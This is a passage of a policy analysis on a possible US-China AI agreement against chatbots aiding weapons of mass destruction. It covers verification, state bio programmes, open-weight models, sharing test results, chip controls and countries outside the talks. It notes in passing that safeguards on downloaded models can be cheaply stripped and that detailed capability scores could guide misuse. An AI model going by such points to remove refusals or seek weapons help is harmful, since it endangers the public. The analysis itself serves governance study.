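The improvement did not last. The Trump administration reaffirmed the agreement with China in October 2017, but the following March US trade officials accused China of continuing to steal commercial secrets. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations. By then Washington was already imposing tariffs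 in a trade war with China, so the threat of further sanctions had lost much of its force.

Governments can easily deny hacking. They can employ contractors, route an attack through other countries, and dismiss the victim's evidence as politically motivated. The 2015 promise made denial easier still because it depended on the hackers' intent. Even if the United States proved that Chinese hackers had copied a turbine design, China could say they did it to study American military engines.

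Negotiators of a rule on weapons assistance could avoid that mistake by defining a breach by what a model does. "No model may give step-by-step help with producing this class of pathogen" is much easier to judge than "no government may knowingly let its models help terrorists". Under the second rule, a government could blame a company, and the company could say the user had seemed to be a vaccine researcher.

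Governments also have less to gain from breaking a rule against chatbots helping terrorists than they had from cheating on the hacking agreement, which gained them valuable secrets. Letting chatbots help terrorists gains a government almost nothing except lower costs for its companies, so it is more likely to break the rule through neglect than through a secret programme. Outsiders who can test the models may notice. They cannot test private models, so a government could again deny breaking the rule with those.

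For the hacking agreement, the most useful public measurements came from private companies that saw attacks on their customers, not from either government. CAISI's and Concordia AI's monitoring of AI models could provide a similar check on an AI agreement. But FireEye's count influenced the debate partly because an American company was reporting that China had improved. Tests of AI models would be most persuasive if each country's experts sometimes reported good news about the other's models.

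An agreement on AI-enabled cyberattacks would have all the problems of the 2015 agreement. A ban would be even harder to enforce because a victim may mistake runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, a problem LaRoche raises about the incident channel.

### Where published rankings put weapons misuse

Few people have tried to rank topics for cooperation, and they have ranked different things. Neither Kimmel's survey of experts nor the document comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues put weapons misuse clearly first.

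In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, list several options without scoring them. The first is an official dialogue on military uses of AI, building on the Lima agreement. The others are to hold a leaders' summit, bring more scientists and technical experts into unofficial talks, and work with Britain and Japan instead if relations with China become too difficult.

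Weapons misuse is not among the headings. Camp and Bachman introduce the possible areas of common governance as "bias, accountability, autonomy, and privacy", which reflects how broadly people still discussed AI governance in early 2025. Their preference for a military dialogue may also reflect where they work. Still, they show that specialists who know both nuclear weapons and China could look for the next step after Lima without starting from misuse by terrorists.

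Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which kinds of joint research would be least dangerous for rivals. They assess four areas of work for four hazards: the research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to sabotage something.

They judge two of these areas less challenging. One is research on ways to verify claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The other is shared protocols, including safety frameworks, risk thresholds and common definitions of an incident. They consider shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder, and say that tests for CBRN capabilities, for example, could leak sensitive information.

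Weapons assistance falls on both sides of that division. American and Chinese experts could write down how a developer should set a threshold, or what sort of incident it should report, using knowledge that both countries already have. Testing a model together would be riskier, because the test questions are sensitive and the techniques for drawing out a model's best answers can also make it more useful. A detailed score for dangerous abilities could also give a target to someone who wanted a model with those abilities.

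Bucknall and colleagues do not rank red lines, and they leave the benefits of cooperation for others to study. Some of the paper's contributors were also involved in other sources: Siddiqui led the document comparison, Scott Singer wrote the *Foreign Affairs* essay with Knight, and Yoshua Bengio signed the Beijing red lines. Agreement among these rankings would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones, but they don't agree that weapons misuse comes first.

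Bucknall and colleagues also describe a way to cooperate without a bargain. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. An American developer could similarly publish a method for removing dangerous biology from training data, and Chinese developers of open-weight models could use it without either government signing an agreement. The developer would have to leave out the list of what to remove, since a terrorist could use it to learn what to study.

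## What does the agreement leave out, and why?

American and Chinese officials find it easiest to talk about terrorists using a chatbot to build weapons of mass destruction. That version of the red line leaves out the two governments' own weapons research, models that anyone can download, serious verification, American controls on AI chips, and the wishes of countries outside the talks. For the most part, the rivals agree only where neither has to give anything up, though the omitted issues would affect them differently. Limits on open-weight models would hurt China most, while looser chip controls would be an American concession. Neither government would welcome scrutiny of its military biology.

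### The governments' own programmes

In May 2026 Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from "non-state actors", a phrase the Seoul ministers and the scientists in London also used. The phrase doesn't cover a scientist who works for an army. It probably wouldn't have covered most of the biological cases that Anthropic published in September either, because those had state or military links.

Each government accuses the other of dangerous biological research. The State Department (2025) wrote in its arms control compliance report that Chinese military medical institutions had worked on toxins with possible weapons uses. It judged that China "probably is capable" of using public AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Pengyu, had dismissed the previous year's findings as "false narratives", according to The Washington Times (2024).

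China has made similar charges. China and Russia said in a joint statement in early 2022 that "bioweapons activities by the United States and its allies" raised serious concerns, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. That April Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, demanded a detailed account of American military activities in biology, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM demands US provides details on biological military activities* (2022). He also asked whether the United States had done research abroad that it bans at home, China Daily reported.

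The American charges are more specific. The State Department names two historical production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, that China has never declared, while the Chinese questions echoed Russian disinformation about laboratories in Ukraine. But the State Department is less certain about China than about Russia and North Korea, which it says outright have offensive programmes. It says that China had one until at least the late 1980s, that it cannot tell whether China fully dismantled it, and that recent Chinese research "raises concern".

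Neither government has explained why it prefers to talk about non-state actors, but both probably have reasons to avoid discussing state programmes. Beijing would have to discuss military research on marine toxins that the State Department says is missing from its annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. Washington would have to explain how its biodefence laboratories use AI, and might face calls for the kind of binding inspections it has opposed since 2001. Both countries also study dangerous agents to defend against them, so their scientists may want help that a public chatbot should refuse. Chan doubts that either side will accept binding limits on military AI.

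Negotiators who write about terrorists may also have a more innocent aim, to fill a gap in the existing rules. The convention already bans states from having biological weapons, but it is a treaty between states. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, considers the danger from non-state actors "structurally under-governed" and Resolution 1540 only a partial remedy.

Both governments do raise state programmes elsewhere. In a November 2025 white paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with effective verification, and China made the same demand at the United Nations that year. The white paper counts 701 inspections in China under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than in any other member state. Many of them are due to China's large chemical industry, but Beijing evidently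 can tolerate inspectors when other countries have to admit them too. In a working paper, the United States (2024) asked members of the Biological Weapons Convention to address bioterrorism in addition to state programmes.

China and the United States each favour scrutiny that they are unlikely to face soon. China can call for a binding protocol while the United States opposes one, and the United States can ask a working group to concentrate on state programmes while questioning whether verification should be legally binding.

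Mistrust has also spread to civilian biology. In October 2026, a month after Trump and Xi met in Washington, media reported that the US Treasury had proposed extending the ban on American investment in certain technologies in China to include biotechnology. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop disrupting normal economic, trade cooperation* (2026). The Treasury has handled much of the AI dialogue, so Chinese officials may wonder whether its questions about biology serve that dialogue or the investment ban.

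### Open-weight models

Preventing terrorists from getting AI help with weapons may require developers to withhold the weights of some models, because people who download a model can remove its refusals. This limit would mainly affect Chinese companies, which publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of these models. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They also warn about hacking. An American developer had found Zhipu's newest model about as good at building cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the chairs say a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough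 to strip out its safeguards.

A restriction would also burden American companies. Airbnb uses Chinese models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one could take six months. Both companies told the committees they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

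The chairs want American developers to offer open-weight models that can compete with the Chinese ones. The committees also examined whether American open-weight strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). A rule against publishing any highly capable model would also block competitive American open-weight models.

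This mixture of safety and commerce worries Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who warned in May against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, according to Concordia AI. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the House inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Even if the chairs are right that the safeguards are easy to remove, Cai may be right that Washington would use this to hold back a competitor. A rule that also applied to American open-weight models would be easier for Beijing to trust.

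*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) sets out several reasons for China to defend open weights. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, so they benefit when programmers around the world improve their models. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a published model. Government offices and the army can run such a model offline, where no foreign supplier can cut it off. Openness also helps Chinese companies win foreign customers who would not send their data to a server in China.

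But Chinese opinion varies. Huang Li, a scholar whose research had state funding, proposes a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights someone could use to work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons. This would apply something close to the red line to the hardest case, models with published weights. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of control: registration for basic models, a security review for frontier ones, and little or no publication for technology that affects national security.

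In July China's Ministry of Commerce discussed limiting foreign access to open and closed models, according to Fortune (2026). Officials may have been as concerned about commercial secrets as about safety, since the meetings also covered punishments for leaking or stealing AI technology. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the discussion to growing worry about the models' hacking abilities.

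Accounts of what followed differ. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, a Washington think tank, has written that Beijing announced draft export controls. But in August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) found that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. As late as November, the House chairs wrote only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" restrictions.

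Webster thinks that a demonstration of AI-assisted work on a new pathogen, even one done safely in a laboratory, could persuade Chinese leaders to act. They might then restrict downloads, or only require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data. Webster also suggests that Chinese officials feel able to wait. Their models trail the best American ones by roughly six months, so the Americans will probably encounter any new danger first. Waiting depends on that gap, and the House chairs argue that it has already closed in hacking.

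Open-weight models also have American defenders. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security (2026). Nvidia profits when more people run AI models, whoever made them. An earlier Just Security article makes a less self-interested case. It argues that companies can copy a closed model by training on its answers, so a government that restricted open models for security reasons would soon have to block access to closed American ones too.

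The EU AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless they are capable enough to pose a systemic risk. The two powers could reach a similar compromise by leaving most open-weight models alone and restricting only those that fail a test for weapons assistance, much as Huang Li proposes. China would keep most of the benefits of openness, but its developers might have to hold back their best models, and the two governments would have to agree on the test.

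### Checking without giving secrets away

Test results can help terrorists and rival governments. If a laboratory reported that a model gives excellent help with one stage of producing a pathogen but poor help with the next, a terrorist would learn when to use that model and when to switch to another. A rival government would learn what the developer does well.

Some Americans openly value this kind of information. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chu added that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials who read this would have good reason not to share their test results.

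Some exchanges give away much less than others:

| What the two sides exchange | What it could give away | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as how to choose harmless stand-in tasks | Very little | How each side tests, but not whether it tests every model |
| Scores for an old model that both can download | How skilled each side's testers are | Whether the two sides' results are comparable |
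| Patterns of attempted misuse | Something about how companies monitor users | Which tactics both should watch for |
| Scores for new models | Each model's strengths and weaknesses | How close a model is to the line |
| The test questions and model answers | Weapons knowledge | Whether the other side's score is correct |

In the second exchange, American and Chinese laboratories might both test the same two-year-old open-weight model on harmless laboratory problems. If the Americans find that it raises novices' success rate by 12 percentage points and the Chinese find 13, each has some reason to take the other's methods seriously. If the Chinese instead find 40, the two sides need to resolve that difference before they discuss a threshold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already tests the skill of chemical laboratories in both countries in a similar way, by sending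 them identical samples.

Chan proposes that the two countries share limited information about attempted misuse, including example prompts and outputs, suspected aims and types of attacker. That might work well for hacking, but in biology an example of a dangerous output could itself be dangerous, so the governments would do better to describe the user's behaviour. For instance, they could report that a user had split one project across several accounts, but leave out the model's answers.

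Each government could also do its own testing and share nothing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring any model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for risks such as bioweapons before it enters the American market. This approach would suit Washington better than Beijing, because Chinese testers cannot download the best American models.

The safest exchanges all show that the other side knows how to test its models, but not that it does so or acts on the results. To find that out, the governments would need to share recent test scores or admit outside evaluators, which neither seems ready to do.

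### Chip controls

A shared position on terrorists also sets aside the dispute that China cares about most, American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Washington loosened these in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to consider some sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In May the department reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies even outside China, Quartz (2026) reported. Exporters now also need a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster. That rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

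Some people see no conflict between chip controls and cooperation. Chan writes that the two countries can "compete vigorously in AI" while reducing the risks they share. Bessent made a similar point when describing the understanding on military decisions. Events so far support this view, since the controls did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting or, if Bessent is right, that understanding.

Others think the chip controls make cooperation harder. Chan expected Xi to seek limits on American efforts to hold back China's AI industry, which suggests that Beijing does not treat safety and chips as separate subjects. The Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that excessive security restrictions complicate cooperation but also make dialogue more urgent. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, calls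 the chip controls "a cautionary tale" because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while they were in force. That doesn't prove the controls failed, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

Washington's chip controls may also work against the red line by making it more expensive for Chinese developers to keep their most dangerous models private and behind filters. A developer that keeps its model private needs chips to answer users' questions as well as to train the model, while one that publishes its weights can leave much of the answering to others. Webster gives this as one reason why Chinese start-ups publish. A company that uses Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's needs four times as many, according to an estimate by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that Cheung and Wang cite.

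On the other hand, with less computing power, Chinese developers may take longer to build models that can give serious help with a weapon. The controls could therefore reduce the danger from each new Chinese model while making its developer more likely to publish it.

### Countries outside the talks

Much of the public case for countries outside the talks has come from Chinese officials and American commentators, who have interests of their own. But the concern is older than AI. In 2023 China and 14 other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention asked for an end to what they considered excessive restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use of chemical materials and equipment. In its white paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs similarly argues that nonproliferation should not impede countries' legitimate rights to use nuclear energy.

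A vaccine institute in Dakar, for example, might run an open-weight model on its own computers. If the two powers stopped developers from publishing models with strong biology skills, the institute would have to apply to an American or Chinese company for access. The company might not recognise the institute's credentials, and the company's government might later cut off the service. Such a cutoff is plausible, because in June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly put export controls on Anthropic's newest models over their hacking abilities, according to FDD.

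American chip policy has caused similar resentment. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that telling a country it is unlikely to win the AI race is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try".

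China offers these countries an alternative. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Chinese open-weight models are a large part of what China can offer them. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. So if Beijing agreed to restrict its best open-weight models, it would lose some influence as well as sales.

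Free models can also make a country dependent. According to a second Lawfare article, Ethiopia built its telephone network with Chinese equipment, then needed years and another Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. A government in this position may fear both losing access to a model and relying on it.

These countries have reason to want safeguards too. An engineered pandemic would probably do the most harm where hospitals are weakest, and a rule against weapons assistance would leave most biological research unrestricted. China is tightening its own export controls on biological items with both peaceful and military uses, even as it criticises other countries' restrictions. The main dispute is over who decides which research is too dangerous. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that renounced nuclear weapons at least received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and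 a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. An AI rule agreed between Washington and Beijing might offer other countries nothing in return.

### Would a narrow agreement crowd out a wider one?

A rule about terrorists could make the issues it leaves out harder to address. After announcing one, leaders could claim they had dealt with AI and biological weapons, and they would feel less pressure to discuss their own countries' laboratories. Cai comes close to this objection when she insists that a few technological powers must not turn AI governance into a closed club.

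The history of nuclear testing partly supports the objection. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had caused much of the public anger. The two superpowers carried out more tests after it than before. In the preamble, the three countries promised to keep negotiating towards a complete ban, but no such treaty opened for signature until 1996. Resolution 1540 has also stayed narrow, and after 22 years it still concerns only non-state actors.

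People who favour a narrow start, as Xiao does, reply that the wider agreement could not have been reached anyway. Officials who work on a small problem learn whom to call, what the other side means by its terms, and whether it keeps its word. The test ban also supports this argument, because the same governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. More recently, the 2024 understanding on nuclear launch came before the one on major military decisions.

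The reply seems stronger for omissions that practice could help resolve. After a year of comparing testing methods, experts will be better placed to discuss scores, and perhaps open-weight models. It is much less clear why those meetings would make either government willing to open its military laboratories.

The history of the complete test ban suggests how to keep a narrow agreement from becoming the last one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons used that meeting, in 1995, to press for a complete test ban, and the members set a 1996 deadline for finishing it. Negotiators met the deadline, although the ban has never entered into force and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. An AI agreement could likewise expire unless its members renewed it, and could let other countries join and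 vote on the renewal.
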